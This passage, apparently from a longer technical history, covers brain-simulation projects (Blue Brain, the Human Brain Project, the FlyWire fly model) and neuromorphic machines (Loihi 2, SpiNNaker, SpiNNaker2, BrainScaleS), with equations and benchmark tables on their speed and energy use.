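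The team began by recording from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain and staining them to show their shapes. Only 2,052 stained well enough to classify, and experts sorted these into 55 types by layer and shape. The team traced 1,009 of them into a computer as three-dimensional trees. Slicing had cut off some branches, so software repaired the trees. It then made copies with small random variations.

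The team then filled a volume of 0.29 cubic millimetres, equal to a cube about two-thirds of a millimetre on each side, with about 31,000 neurons, following estimates of how densely each type occurs in each layer of the cortex. On average, each traced neuron supplied the shape for about 31 neurons in the model.

Next came the electrical behaviour. Unlike an integrate-and-fire neuron, a detailed neuron is a branching tree, so the software divides it into many short segments, each with its own voltage, and calculates the current flowing between neighbours. Each segment also has ion channels, which are pores in the membrane that let particular charged atoms through. Their equations follow the Hodgkin–Huxley model:

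C · dV/dt = −gNa · m³h · (V − ENa) − gK · n⁴ · (V − EK) − gL · (V − EL) + I

V is the segment's voltage, C its capacitance and I the current arriving from synapses and neighbouring segments. The first term on the right is the sodium current, the second the potassium current and the third a steady leak. Each g is the conductance when all channels of that kind are open, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n are the fractions of each kind of gate that are open, and each changes with the voltage according to its own equation.

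A sodium channel conducts only when its three m gates and one h gate are all open. At rest m is about 0.05 and h about 0.6, so the open fraction is 0.05³ × 0.6, or less than one channel in ten thousand. If incoming signals raise the voltage and m climbs to 0.9 before h has time to fall, the fraction jumps to 0.44. Sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and opens more gates. This runaway feedback is the spike, and an integrate-and-fire model replaces it with a threshold.

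Cortical neurons have many more kinds of channel than these two, at densities that vary along the branches, and nobody can measure all of them in one cell. Blue Brain instead used a search program that tries many sets of densities, keeps those whose simulated spikes look most like the recordings, varies them and tries again. The densities it finds reproduce the recordings, but other sets might do so equally well. Classifying neurons by both shape and electrical behaviour gave 207 kinds.

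The connections were the hardest part because nobody had mapped the wiring of this tissue. The team's software looked for every place where one neuron's axon, its output fibre, came close enough to touch another neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive input. Such near-touches far outnumber real synapses, so the software discarded most of them until the remainder matched measurements of how closely synapses are spaced along an axon and how many usually link a connected pair of neurons. This left about 8 million connections with about 37 million synapses, or four to five per connection. The procedure is partly random, so every run gives slightly different wiring. A later study by the same group, *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity*, analysed seven versions.

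Finally, the team assigned each synapse a type, with a strength and response pattern taken from experiments on a limited number of neuron pairs. They also added input fibres from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex.

### What the rat model reproduced

Markram and colleagues reported that the finished block reproduced a range of results from brain slices and living animals "without parameter tuning", meaning that they had fitted the individual neurons to recordings but did not adjust the assembled network to match these experiments. They also checked the model against data they had not used to build it. This is stronger evidence than IBM had for its cat-scale network, whose activity resembled recordings only in a general way.

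In the model, changing the chemical conditions around the neurons made the network switch sharply between synchronous activity, in which many neurons fired together, and asynchronous activity, in which they fired more independently. Markram and colleagues suggested that a real cortex might operate near this boundary and use it to switch between ways of processing information.

The Blue Brain researchers called their model a first draft, and it had large gaps. They classified neurons only by layer, local shape and electrical behaviour, because they lacked enough data on genes or long-distance connections. They left out two known types from the deepest layer because the neurons were stained too poorly to trace, and for a few rare types they used shapes from neighbouring layers. The synapses had no learning rule. The simulated block of tissue received spikes from simulated thalamic fibres, but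 it had no link to the rest of a brain, a body or a task. The experiments it reproduced concerned the tissue's activity, and none tested whether the tissue could do anything useful for the animal.

The block had 31,000 neurons, about 50,000 times fewer than IBM's cat-scale network and nearly three million times fewer than a human brain. It appeared six years after Markram made his ten-year promise.

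### The open letter

By then Markram had lost control of the Human Brain Project. In early 2014 a dispute broke out among neuroscientists inside and outside the consortium. It escalated that July, when researchers sent the European Commission an open letter. They asked for a review of the project's science and management and for an independent steering committee, and threatened to boycott the project. The letter had about 750 signatures by September.

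The immediate dispute was over the managers' decision to move cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, out of the project's core. The managers replied that the computing platforms had to come first and that research on cognition would grow later. The critics' larger objection was to the project's goal. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, argued that a large-scale simulation was radically premature. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said the people behind the project had no idea how to make such a large system learn.

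A mediation committee of 27 members began work in autumn 2014 and reported in March 2015. Its scientific recommendations, as Pipa and colleagues list them, amounted to substantial criticism of the original plan. The committee told the consortium to choose concrete objectives it could reach within the project's lifetime, concentrate on fewer activities and describe its goals accurately. It also wanted the project to restore cognitive neuroscience and open part of its budget to outside researchers.

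The consortium accepted all of this. A 22-member governing board replaced the three-person executive committee that Markram had led. The new leadership paired neuroscientists with engineers on joint projects and combined Blue Brain's bottom-up method with top-down research, which starts from behaviour and works back to the brain activity that could produce it. Pipa and colleagues found that the early dispute still divided the field a decade later.

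### Two verdicts on €607 million

The Human Brain Project closed in September 2023 without a simulated human brain. In a 2023 *Nature* feature by Miryam Naddaf, which Redian News reposted, Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist and a member of the project, called its output "fragmented and mosaic-like". He did not see the brain, he said, only "bits of the brain". Frégnac had made a similar complaint in 2014, in a *Nature* article that he wrote with Gilles Laurent under the title *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*

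The official evaluation was much more favourable. Pipa and colleagues, a panel of five scientists working for the European Commission, concluded that the project had delivered on its main objective, which they defined as building research infrastructure. That infrastructure is EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers find brain data, models and software and get time on supercomputers. At the project's close it had about 8,500 returning users from nearly 1,500 institutions. Its best-known component is an atlas of the human brain with more than 200 maps of regions, which anatomists drew from tissue sections 20 micrometres thick. The panel also credited the project with more than 3,000 publications, 12 new companies and progress in neuromorphic computing.

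The evaluators and the critics judged the project against different promises. The critics are right about the simulation, and nothing in the evaluation contradicts them. Pipa and colleagues accept that linking small-scale brain activity to behaviour is at an early stage, and that few researchers have the resources to simulate large models cell by cell. The panel has good evidence that scientists use the infrastructure the project built. However, user numbers do not measure how much new knowledge resulted, and the panel did not estimate what the same €607 million would have produced as ordinary grants, which is roughly what the open letter's signatories had asked for.

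The project's most promising medical result, the Virtual Epileptic Patient, uses a much simpler kind of model than Blue Brain's. It builds a network from a patient's brain scans, in which a few equations describe the average activity of the cells in each region. Doctors simulate seizures on this network to estimate where the patient's seizures start, which helps surgeons decide what tissue to remove. A clinical trial called EPINOV was testing the method but had not yet produced results when the panel finished its work in July 2024.

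The Commission granted EBRAINS a further €38 million to run until 2026. That is about €13 million a year, compared with an average of €61 million for the Human Brain Project. The operators have since added an atlas of the developing mouse brain and a platform for human brain images, according to a progress report on CORDIS.

### After Blue Brain

Blue Brain ended in December 2024, after almost 20 years. Markram and some of his former colleagues carried its software and models into a non-profit foundation, the Open Brain Institute. Papers from the project have continued to appear. In January 2026, Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues published *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, which describes a model of several neighbouring regions of the rat's sensory cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. They have released the model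 and most of the software for anyone to use.

This model has about 135 times as many neurons as the 2015 block, but the team drew their shapes from only 1,017 traced neurons, eight more than before. The team therefore used each traced shape for about 4,100 model neurons on average. The growth came from computing power, better atlases and better rules, with few new measurements of cells. Where data on young rats were missing, the team substituted data from mice, adult animals or other parts of the cortex.

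Reimann and colleagues also tested the assumption on which the 2015 model depended, that the shape and position of neurons largely determine which ones connect. They compared the model's wiring with a map of mouse cortex that other researchers had made by electron microscopy, which can show individual synapses. Rules based on shape and position worked for excitatory neurons, which make their targets more likely to fire, and for one major class of inhibitory neurons, which make their targets less likely to fire. The rules failed for two other inhibitory classes, whose neurons select particular targets, or particular parts of them, more often than chance contact would predict. The team had to add extra rules for these cells.

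### The fruit fly: wiring that researchers have measured

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome, a map of neurons and the connections between them, for the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. The map, which the consortium traced from electron-microscope images, covers about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Before that, the only complete connectome of an adult animal was that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

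Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's map into a working model, which they published in *Nature* in 2024. It uses point neurons much like those that Markram had dismissed in IBM's simulation. With v for the membrane potential above rest and g for the input still acting on the neuron, the equations are

- dv/dt = (g − v) / 20 ms
- dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

A neuron spikes when v passes 7 millivolts, then resets and cannot spike again for 2.2 milliseconds. When a spike arrives from another neuron, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between them if the connection is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If 100 excitatory synapses link a pair, one spike raises g by 27.5 millivolts, and v peaks about 9 milliseconds later at 4.3 millivolts, below the threshold. A single spike would have to arrive through about 162 synapses to make the receiving neuron fire. Most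 pairs have fewer than 100, so a neuron usually needs several inputs close together in time to spike.

Shiu's team gave the model sensory input and followed the spikes through the network. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model identified other neurons that respond to taste and that a living fly needs to start feeding. The team then used the model to predict which neurons in the feeding region would drive the fly's motor neurons, and confirmed the predictions in live flies with optogenetics, which uses light to switch on chosen neurons. The model also identified a small circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae when something touches them.

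The fly model made correct predictions about behaviour with the simplest spiking neurons, although Markram's side had argued that simplified neurons miss what matters. Blue Brain's much more detailed model could not be used to make such predictions. The fly model's accuracy appears to have come mostly from the measured wiring. But the behaviours it predicted involved short paths from a sense organ to a muscle, and the same method might do worse on behaviour that depends on memory or on the fly's internal state.

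### Running the fly on a neuromorphic chip

In 2025 a team at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories ran Shiu's model on Loihi 2, Intel's second neuromorphic research chip. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first simulation of a realistic, sizeable connectome on neuromorphic hardware.

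The difficulty was memory, because each Loihi 2 core has only 128 kilobytes for storing synapses. Most of the fly's neurons have a modest number of connections, but one receives input from 10,356 others, far more than the 256 input lines TrueNorth allowed. For the first version, the team had to remove some connections from the busiest neurons and still needed 20 chips.

The version that worked relied on the model's weights never changing. Many neurons send input of the same strength to the same target, so they can share one stored entry that adds that amount to the target. The neuron with the most inputs then needed no more than 165 entries instead of 10,356. This increases traffic, because every spike now travels as a separate message to each of its targets. In this form the whole connectome fitted onto 12 chips.

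Wang and colleagues measured how long Loihi 2 and Brian 2 took to simulate one second of activity. Brian 2, a program that ran on ordinary processors, was their reference.

| Test | Brian 2 | Loihi 2, steps of 0.1 ms | Loihi 2, steps of 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar experiment | 4.4 s | 0.054 s | 0.012 s |
| Every neuron firing 0.5 times a second | 10.1 s | 0.19 s | 0.096 s |
| Every neuron firing 5 times a second | 10.7 s | 0.95 s | 0.76 s |
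| Every neuron firing 40 times a second | 14.0 s | 5.8 s | 4.8 s |

The team put the advantage at roughly 3 to 350 times. The higher figure comes from the sugar experiment with 1-millisecond steps; with 0.1-millisecond steps, the advantage was about 82 times. Only about 0.3% of the neurons fired in that experiment, which suits a chip that does little work without spikes. When every neuron fired 40 times a second, the advantage shrank to less than threefold and Loihi 2 ran several times slower than a real fly. The tests with uniform firing measured only the work of delivering spikes, because the team had made the synapses too weak to affect their targets.

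Loihi 2's firing rates mostly matched Brian 2's. The team traced the remaining differences to two simplifications: how it delivered the sugar signal and a cap on the 1,091 strongest weights. Its benchmarks show that Loihi 2 is fast at simulating networks with little activity, but they did not measure energy use or compare it with graphics processors, which most laboratories would otherwise buy.

### Why scale has not produced intelligence

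Other groups have kept building larger models. In 2025 researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle and partners in Japan simulated an entire mouse cortex, with branching neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Several teams have run networks approaching the scale of a human brain, but Wang and colleagues note that these are highly simplified, partly because no complete map of the human brain's connections exists. They estimate that storing the brain's synaptic weights would take about a petabyte (a million gigabytes), assuming 10¹⁵ synapses, and expect realistic models at that scale to need more than today's largest supercomputers can provide.

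More computing power would not reveal the strengths of the synapses. An electron microscope shows where a synapse is and roughly how big it is, but not how strongly it acts. Shiu's model gives every synapse in the fly's brain the same strength. Blue Brain took its strengths from experiments on certain kinds of neuron pairs and used rules to extend them to the many untested kinds. In the 2015 model, a general change in conditions could switch the whole network sharply between synchronous and asynchronous activity.

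Even accurate averages would not be enough, because what an animal has learned depends on the strengths of particular synapses. Randomly shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained language model would preserve their number, average and spread, but the model would produce gibberish. A simulation that draws its wiring and synaptic strengths from statistics has a similar problem. It could acquire useful strengths by learning, but the 2015 rat model had no lasting changes in its synapses, and the Loihi 2 version of the fly depends on fixed weights. Hinton's 2014 objection was about this problem, which a faster supercomputer does not solve.

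Blue Brain's simulated block of cortex also lacked the task and measure of error that deep learning uses to learn, so its builders could judge it only by whether its activity looked like that of real tissue. The 2010 proposal had included a better test, comparing robots driven by simulated brains with animals. In its last years the Human Brain Project connected some models to robots, including WhiskEye, a whiskered robot that learned to recognise objects and places. But these were separate models, each built for one function, and the project never tested what a complete simulated brain could do in a body.

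## SpiNNaker: spiking networks on a million small processors

Steve Furber, a co-designer of the original ARM processor, led a group at the University of Manchester that built SpiNNaker (short for spiking neural network architecture), a supercomputer made of small, ordinary processors. Its brain-like part is the network connecting them. The Human Brain Project helped fund the machine.

### Neurons in software, spikes in packets

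Each SpiNNaker chip has 18 ARM968 cores, which are low-power processors for embedded devices, and 128 megabytes of shared memory. Every core runs a program that calculates the equations for its own group of neurons. Researchers can change the neuron model or learning rule by writing a different program, whereas TrueNorth's users had to use the neuron IBM had built. The cores have no floating-point hardware, so they use fixed-point numbers, which keep a set number of digits after the point.

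When a neuron fires, its core sends out a packet containing little more than a 32-bit number that identifies the neuron. Each chip has a router with a table listing which of the six neighbouring chips, and which of its own cores, should receive a copy. The router copies the packet only where the routes split, a method called multicast. One packet can therefore reach thousands of neurons, while a TrueNorth neuron could send its spikes to only one input line. The receiving core fetches the list of the sending neuron's synapses from shared memory and adds each weight to the target neuron's input for the time step in which it should take effect, because spikes in the brain take a millisecond or so to arrive.

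SpiNNaker has no global synchronisation. Each core starts its next time step when its own timer goes off, whereas in many supercomputer simulations each processor waits until all the others have finished the current step. Knight and Furber (2016), in *Synapse-Centric Mapping of Cortical Models to the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic Architecture*, point out that each core must therefore finish its work within a fixed time. This suits a robot, which has to keep up with events in real time.

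### Lost packets and unrepeatable runs

SpiNNaker gives no extra time to a core that falls behind, so spikes can be lost. In *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018) explain that the machine drops a spike if the receiving core stays busy for too long. Much of the trouble comes from bursts, because cores that begin a time step together also tend to send their packets together, and the network handles such heavy traffic badly. The team solved this by making each core wait a random time at the start of every step and space out its packets.

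*Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) describes software that deliberately drops some spikes. Each step lasts 100 microseconds, and 10 microseconds before it ends, the cores discard any spikes they have not yet processed. The simulation stays on time whatever the network does, but it loses information when activity peaks.

Timing also explains why two runs of the same network can differ. Each board of 48 chips has its own clock crystal, and no two crystals are identical, so the boards drift apart. A spike sent late in a step might arrive within that step in one run and during the next step in another. Whether a core has time to process a spike also depends on how much other traffic arrives first. Rhodes and colleagues kept the boards aligned to within 5 microseconds by sending a timing signal every two seconds. They call the system deterministic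 and predictable, but their evidence is that every step finished on time and that they could account for every spike, not that two runs produced the same spikes. In *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) write that cores in the successor chip can get out of phase under heavy load, and that they cannot guarantee exact reproducibility.

TrueNorth and its software simulator produced identical spikes, so an engineer could replay a fault, whereas a fault on SpiNNaker may not recur. This matters less for simulating brain tissue, because the simulated networks are so irregular that researchers compare runs by their statistics anyway.

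### The billion-neuron goal

The Manchester group aimed to simulate up to a billion neurons in real time, a little over 1% of a human brain. The machine reached its full size in October 2018, with 57,600 chips and 1,036,800 cores in ten racks that draw about 100 kilowatts. A billion neurons would be roughly 1,000 per core. The design assumed that each neuron receives about 1,000 synapses and that a time step of one millisecond is short enough. Scholze and colleagues put the original chip's capacity at 16,000 neurons, which comes to about 920 million for the whole machine, so the goal is plausible on paper for networks that fit these assumptions.

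By May 2018, the largest network run on SpiNNaker, measured in synapses, was the one used by van Albada and colleagues, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Earlier runs had up to 250,000 neurons but no more than 86 million synapses. Even with better software, Rhodes and colleagues fitted only 192 to 256 neurons of the van Albada network on a chip. At that density, the million-core machine would hold 11 to 15 million neurons, a little over a hundredth of the billion-neuron goal. The machine could therefore reach a billion neurons only in networks with far fewer synapses per neuron than the cortex has.

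### One square millimetre of cortex

Van Albada and colleagues ran the cortical microcircuit model that Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface. It has about two and a half times as many neurons and eight times as many synapses as Blue Brain's 2015 block of rat cortex, but its neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons without branches. The model divides them into eight populations, one excitatory and one inhibitory in each of four layers, and connects them at random with probabilities taken from anatomical studies.

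The microcircuit has become the standard test for machines that simulate brain tissue. It is the smallest network in which each neuron can have a realistic number of synapses, around 10,000, while about one in ten possible pairs of neurons is connected. Some of these synapses come from outside the simulated patch, and the model replaces them with a steady current or random spikes. A larger piece of cortex has only slightly more synapses per neuron, so simulating it mainly requires more hardware. The microcircuit is hard for SpiNNaker to simulate because it has ten times as many synapses per neuron as the chip's designers planned for. Its synaptic currents also fade within half a millisecond, so it needs time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a tenth of the planned length.

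*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects 14 results for the microcircuit from 2018 to 2023. Its authors include Furber, Rhodes and the developers of rival simulators for ordinary processors and GPUs. Ten seconds of the network's activity contain about 2.5 million spikes, which cause 9.6 billion synaptic events. Researchers first check that the firing rates, the irregularity of the spikes and the correlations between neurons match a reference simulation. They then measure how long the machine takes to simulate one second of activity, and divide the energy it uses by the number of synaptic events. They leave out the time and energy needed to build the network and load it.

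### The results, 2018 to 2023

Van Albada and colleagues ran the model on six SpiNNaker boards, 20 times slower than real time. A core running at 200 megahertz has 200,000 clock cycles per millisecond, and the design allows about 20,000 for updating neurons and 180,000 for processing synapses. The model used time steps a tenth as long as the design assumes, which raised the cycles needed for neurons to 200,000, and ten times as many synapses, which raised the cycles needed for synapses to 1.8 million. By their calculation, the total was therefore 2 million cycles, ten times what the core has, and overheads doubled the delay.

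SpiNNaker used 5.9 microjoules per synaptic event, though Senk and colleagues later listed 4.4 for the same run. NEST, a simulation program for ordinary processors, used 5.8 on a small cluster of servers and ran 4.6 times slower than real time. The purpose-built machine was slower than the cluster and no more efficient, but it was just as accurate. Its results differed from NEST's by no more than two NEST runs with different random numbers differed from each other. The team blamed the slow speed and high energy use on software that spread the model too thinly over the boards, and expected better software to reach real time and cut the energy to about 0.03 microjoules per synaptic event.

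Later that year, in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*, Knight and Nowotny (2018) ran the model on a single NVIDIA V100 GPU, 1.8 times slower than real time. They estimated its energy at 0.47 microjoules per event, because they had no V100 at hand to measure. A small Jetson module used 0.30 microjoules but ran about 26 times slower than real time. They also noted that SpiNNaker needed ten hours to set up and load the model. This delay may matter more than run speed to researchers who are still developing a model, because they change it often.

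Rhodes and colleagues then reached real time on the same SpiNNaker chips with new software. Previously, each core had both updated its neurons and processed all their incoming spikes. In the new software, one core updated 64 neurons while three others processed their incoming spikes, and the cores exchanged data through the chip's shared memory. This greatly reduced the number of packets. The team kept the simulation running in real time for 12 hours, in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

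The energy fell to between 0.60 and 0.63 microjoules, a tenth of the earlier figure but 20 times what van Albada's team had hoped for. About 70 to 75% of it was energy the boards would have used even when idle. Because of the discarded spikes, the simulations processed 0.76% or 2.98% fewer synaptic events than NEST, depending on how the team supplied the outside input, but the network's statistics still matched NEST's.

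SpiNNaker held the speed record for less than two years. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, ran the microcircuit faster than real time on one server with two 64-core AMD processors. They used NEST, which stores every weight in high precision, and did not tune it to this model. By 2023 a single gaming GPU, NVIDIA's RTX 4090, ran the model almost four times faster than real time. The fastest result that Senk and colleagues list, from the same year, used neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

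| Year | Machine | Time to simulate one second | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 s | 5.9 µJ |
| 2018 | NEST on 3 servers | 4.6 s | 5.8 µJ |
| 2018 | One V100 GPU | 1.8 s | 0.47 µJ (estimate) |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 s | 0.60–0.63 µJ |
| 2021 | NEST on 1 server | 0.67 s | 0.33 µJ |
| 2021 | NEST on 2 servers | 0.53 s | 0.48 µJ |
| 2023 | One RTX 4090 GPU | 0.27 s | 0.074 µJ |
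| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 0.05 s | 0.048 µJ |

### Purpose-built machines against ordinary ones

Kurth and colleagues concluded that "conventional architectures keep pace with dedicated hardware", and the table supports this for SpiNNaker. Its chip stayed the same while other companies' customers paid for several generations of faster processors and GPUs, which brain researchers could buy. SpiNNaker beat the 2018 cluster on energy by a factor of ten, but it never beat the GPUs. The neuroAIx result makes a stronger case for specialised design, because it ran five times faster than the RTX 4090 using much older manufacturing technology, though it saved only about a third of the energy. Even so, neuroAIx used between 60,000 and 2.5 million times as much energy per synaptic event as van Albada and colleagues estimate for the brain.

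The benchmark has a weakness that affects every machine in the table. Senk and colleagues report that replacing all the weights in a group with their average doesn't change the result of the correlation test. A 2022 run on an IBM machine recalculated the connections from random seeds whenever it needed them, instead of storing them. If the network had learned something, its individual weights would matter and the machine would have to store them. The microcircuit therefore measures how fast a machine delivers spikes, and performance could be much worse when synapses change. In SpiNNaker's 2018 software, a simple form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity cut both the number of neurons a core could hold and the rate of input they could receive by a factor of seven.

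SpiNNaker's designers reply that the comparison is between chips of very different ages. SpiNNaker's smallest features measure 130 nanometres, compared with 12 for the V100 and 5 for the RTX 4090. Senk and colleagues assume that speed rises in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, and so with the square of the reduction in feature size. Under that assumption, going from 130 to 12 nanometres would make SpiNNaker about 117 times faster, well ahead of any GPU in the table.

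This shows that the design was good for its time, but the projection is doubtful. It assumes that power per unit of chip area stays constant as transistors shrink, and Senk and colleagues acknowledge that this has held less and less below 65 nanometres. Communication also limits speed. At 100 times real time, each 0.1-millisecond step would last one microsecond, and Rhodes and colleagues measured 0.5 microseconds for a packet to pass through one router and 0.9 to cross between boards. The designers expected SpiNNaker2, with 22-nanometre features, to be about ten times denser and more energy-efficient than SpiNNaker, while the square rule predicts a 35-fold gain.

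Rhodes and colleagues make a stronger argument about scale. They note that the GPU results are for a network that fits in one GPU's memory, and that performance would probably suffer once several GPUs had to exchange spikes. SpiNNaker already spreads the model over many boards, so they expect it to keep its speed and its energy per event as networks grow. This is still a prediction. A good test would be a model of the macaque visual system that joins 32 areas, each an adapted microcircuit. Senk and colleagues report that researchers have run it with NEST and with two GPU simulators, far slower than real time, but they list no SpiNNaker run.

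The designers also stress flexibility. SpiNNaker is more flexible than other neuromorphic chips because it can run any neuron model that someone can program. The claim is weaker against GPUs, which are also programmable and which many more people know how to program. In a talk summarised in *Building on models*, Rhodes said that neuromorphic machines lack the well-defined layers of software that ordinary processors have, so getting good performance means working on everything from the problem's definition to the communication hardware. The improvement between 2018 and 2019 required this kind of work. SpiNNaker's clearest advantage is its guarantee that every step finishes on time, which matters more for a robot than a high average speed.

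### SpiNNaker2

A group at the Dresden University of Technology developed SpiNNaker2 with the University of Manchester. The chip has the same area as the first one, 102 square millimetres, but has 152 cores instead of 18 and 11 times as much on-chip memory. It still runs neurons in software and sends spikes as multicast packets, which can now also carry data. The cores can do floating-point arithmetic, and each has extra circuits for exponentials and random numbers, which neuron models and learning rules often use.

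The biggest change is a matrix accelerator in every core, a grid of 64 multiply-accumulate units that work on 8-bit numbers. Scholze and colleagues measured 4.5 trillion operations a second with all cores at their full speed of 300 megahertz. The chip performs about 2.1 trillion operations a second per watt at that speed, and about 2.7 trillion at half the speed and a lower voltage.

NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a GPU module for robots and other small devices, is rated at 67 trillion operations a second on 25 watts. That is 15 times SpiNNaker2's speed, and the efficiency, about 2.7 trillion operations a second per watt, equals SpiNNaker2's best. The comparison probably favors the Jetson somewhat, because its figures come from its data sheet, while the SpiNNaker2 team measured its own chip at work.

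All these figures are for data already on the chip. Scholze and colleagues also timed six neural-network layers with the data in separate memory chips, where a large model's data would be. They ran the same layers on the Jetson and on NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. Two of the layers show how much the results depend on the workload.

| Layer | SpiNNaker2 | Jetson Orin Nano | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
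| Smaller fully connected layer | 0.11 ms, 0.064 mJ | 0.33 ms, 1.0 mJ | 0.012 ms, 1.3 mJ |
| Larger matrix multiplication | 24.5 ms, 17 mJ | 0.97 ms, 8.0 mJ | 0.034 ms, 4.2 mJ |

On the small layer, SpiNNaker2 used a twentieth of the A100's energy. The A100 draws more than 100 watts even under light load, while SpiNNaker2 draws less than one. On the larger matrix multiplication, an operation language models rely on, SpiNNaker2 took about 700 times as long as the A100 and used four times the energy, mostly because of delays in fetching data from memory. It used the least energy on four of the six layers and the most on both matrix multiplications. Scholze and colleagues say that SpiNNaker2 is not a pure deep learning accelerator and that its memory bandwidth limits it on large models.

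They expect larger energy savings from networks that compute only when something changes. In one small language model, units send a signal only after crossing a threshold. Processing one input at a time, the model used 65 millijoules on SpiNNaker2 and 1,190 millijoules on an A100 GPU, but took eight times as long on SpiNNaker2. SpiNNaker2 can also train spiking networks on the chip, using a version of backpropagation that sends error signals as packets. In one experiment, it used 31% as much energy per training step as an RTX 4070 GPU.

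The spiking software is less mature than the chip. It keeps all weights in the cores' own memory, about 20 megabytes in total, which is too little to hold the microcircuit's 300 million synapses even at one bit each. Scholze and colleagues write that demonstrations of neuromorphic hardware in general are "still lacking behind mainstream AI".

The largest SpiNNaker2 machine, in Dresden, has about 35,000 chips and 5 million cores in eight racks. Its announced capacity of 5.2 billion neurons is based on 150,000 per chip, and no one has run a network that large. In mid-2026 the team was still developing the software to run large networks across the whole machine. Sandia National Laboratories and Leipzig University have also received SpiNNaker2 systems.

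## BrainScaleS: neurons built as analogue circuits

SpiNNaker's cores calculate the neuron equation in software, one time step at a time. Physicists at Heidelberg University instead built the BrainScaleS chips, on which each neuron is an electrical circuit whose voltage rises and falls as the equation describes. Only the spikes that pass between neurons are digital.

### A voltage that obeys the equation

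Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, describe the circuit with the leaky integrate-and-fire equation in a slightly different form:

C · dV/dt = −g · (V − E) + I

V is a real voltage across a capacitor on the chip, C is the capacitance, E is the resting voltage and g is the conductance of the leak. Synapse circuits feed the current I into the capacitor, whose charging replaces the additions and multiplications that a digital chip would perform at every step.

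The neuron's time constant is C/g, which is around 10 to 20 milliseconds in a nerve cell. A capacitor on a chip is tiny and its currents are comparatively large, so it charges and discharges much faster. In the experiments of Cramer and colleagues, the time constant was 5.7 microseconds and the chip ran about 1,000 times faster than biology. The first BrainScaleS machine ran 10,000 times faster than biology. At that rate, one second of operation covers nearly three hours of brain activity, and learning that takes an animal three weeks would take three minutes.

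All the circuits work at once, so a large network runs as fast as a small one. However, neurons cannot share a circuit, as Heinemann and Schemmel (2026) explain in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, so the number of circuits limits the size of the network. A SpiNNaker core, by contrast, can take on more neurons if the user accepts a slower run. The analogue circuits also cannot wait for a late spike, so a large system has to tolerate losing a few spikes.

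### From FACETS to a whole wafer

BrainScaleS grew out of FACETS (Fast Analog Computing with Emergent Transient States), a five-year EU project that began in September 2005 and involved about 80 scientists in seven countries. One of its goals was to fit about 200,000 neurons and 50 million synapses on a single silicon wafer. The EU continued the funding through two later projects, one also called BrainScaleS and the other the Human Brain Project.

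Manufacturers normally cut a wafer into separate chips, but the Heidelberg group left its 20-centimetre wafers whole and added wiring between the 384 chips on each. According to *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026), every chip has 512 neuron circuits and 114,688 synapses. A wafer therefore has 196,608 neuron circuits and, according to *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues, 2017), about 43 million usable synapses. That is 98% of the FACETS goal for neurons and 87% of the goal for synapses, much closer than IBM or the Human Brain Project came to their largest promises.

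The two totals are hard to use together. One neuron circuit has about 220 inputs, and users can join up to 64 circuits to make a neuron with about 14,000. A neuron with the 7,000 synapses typical of human cortex would take 32 circuits, so the wafer would hold about 6,000 such neurons. By Schmitt and colleagues' figures, one published cortex model of 14,375 neurons takes up 352 of the wafer's chips but uses only 3.5 million synapses.

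By 2017 the group had installed 20 wafers in five cabinets. Each wafer has a maximum design power of 2 kilowatts. Dividing that power by the rate of synaptic events gives 3.6 to 10 nanojoules per event for two published networks. SpiNNaker's best energy per event on the cortical microcircuit was at least 60 times higher, though the networks differ and the BrainScaleS figures use a design limit instead of measured power. Speed explains much of the advantage, because a machine that runs 10,000 times faster spreads its constant power over many more events per second.

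### BrainScaleS-2

The first machine could change its synapses only by spike-timing-dependent plasticity, and researchers could adjust little about the rule. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) describes this as the machine's main shortcoming, which the designers had recognised from the start. For BrainScaleS-2 they put small digital processors on the chip beside the analogue circuits, so that researchers can program the learning rule. They also increased synaptic weights from 4 bits to 6 and added converters that read all the neurons' membrane voltages in parallel. The chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses and runs about 1,000 times faster than biology.

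In 2020 the group planned to build BrainScaleS-2 on wafers too, and to run experiments across several hundred wafers. It has since scaled up in much smaller steps. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025) describe a case for up to 24 separate chips in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, and measure spike delays on a prototype with four. They expect a rack of 120 chips to hold about 61,000 neurons and 15 million synapses, roughly a third of the capacity of one first-generation wafer. The longest delay between chips is 1.3 microseconds, which corresponds to 1.3 milliseconds in a brain, so the links are fast enough for many networks.

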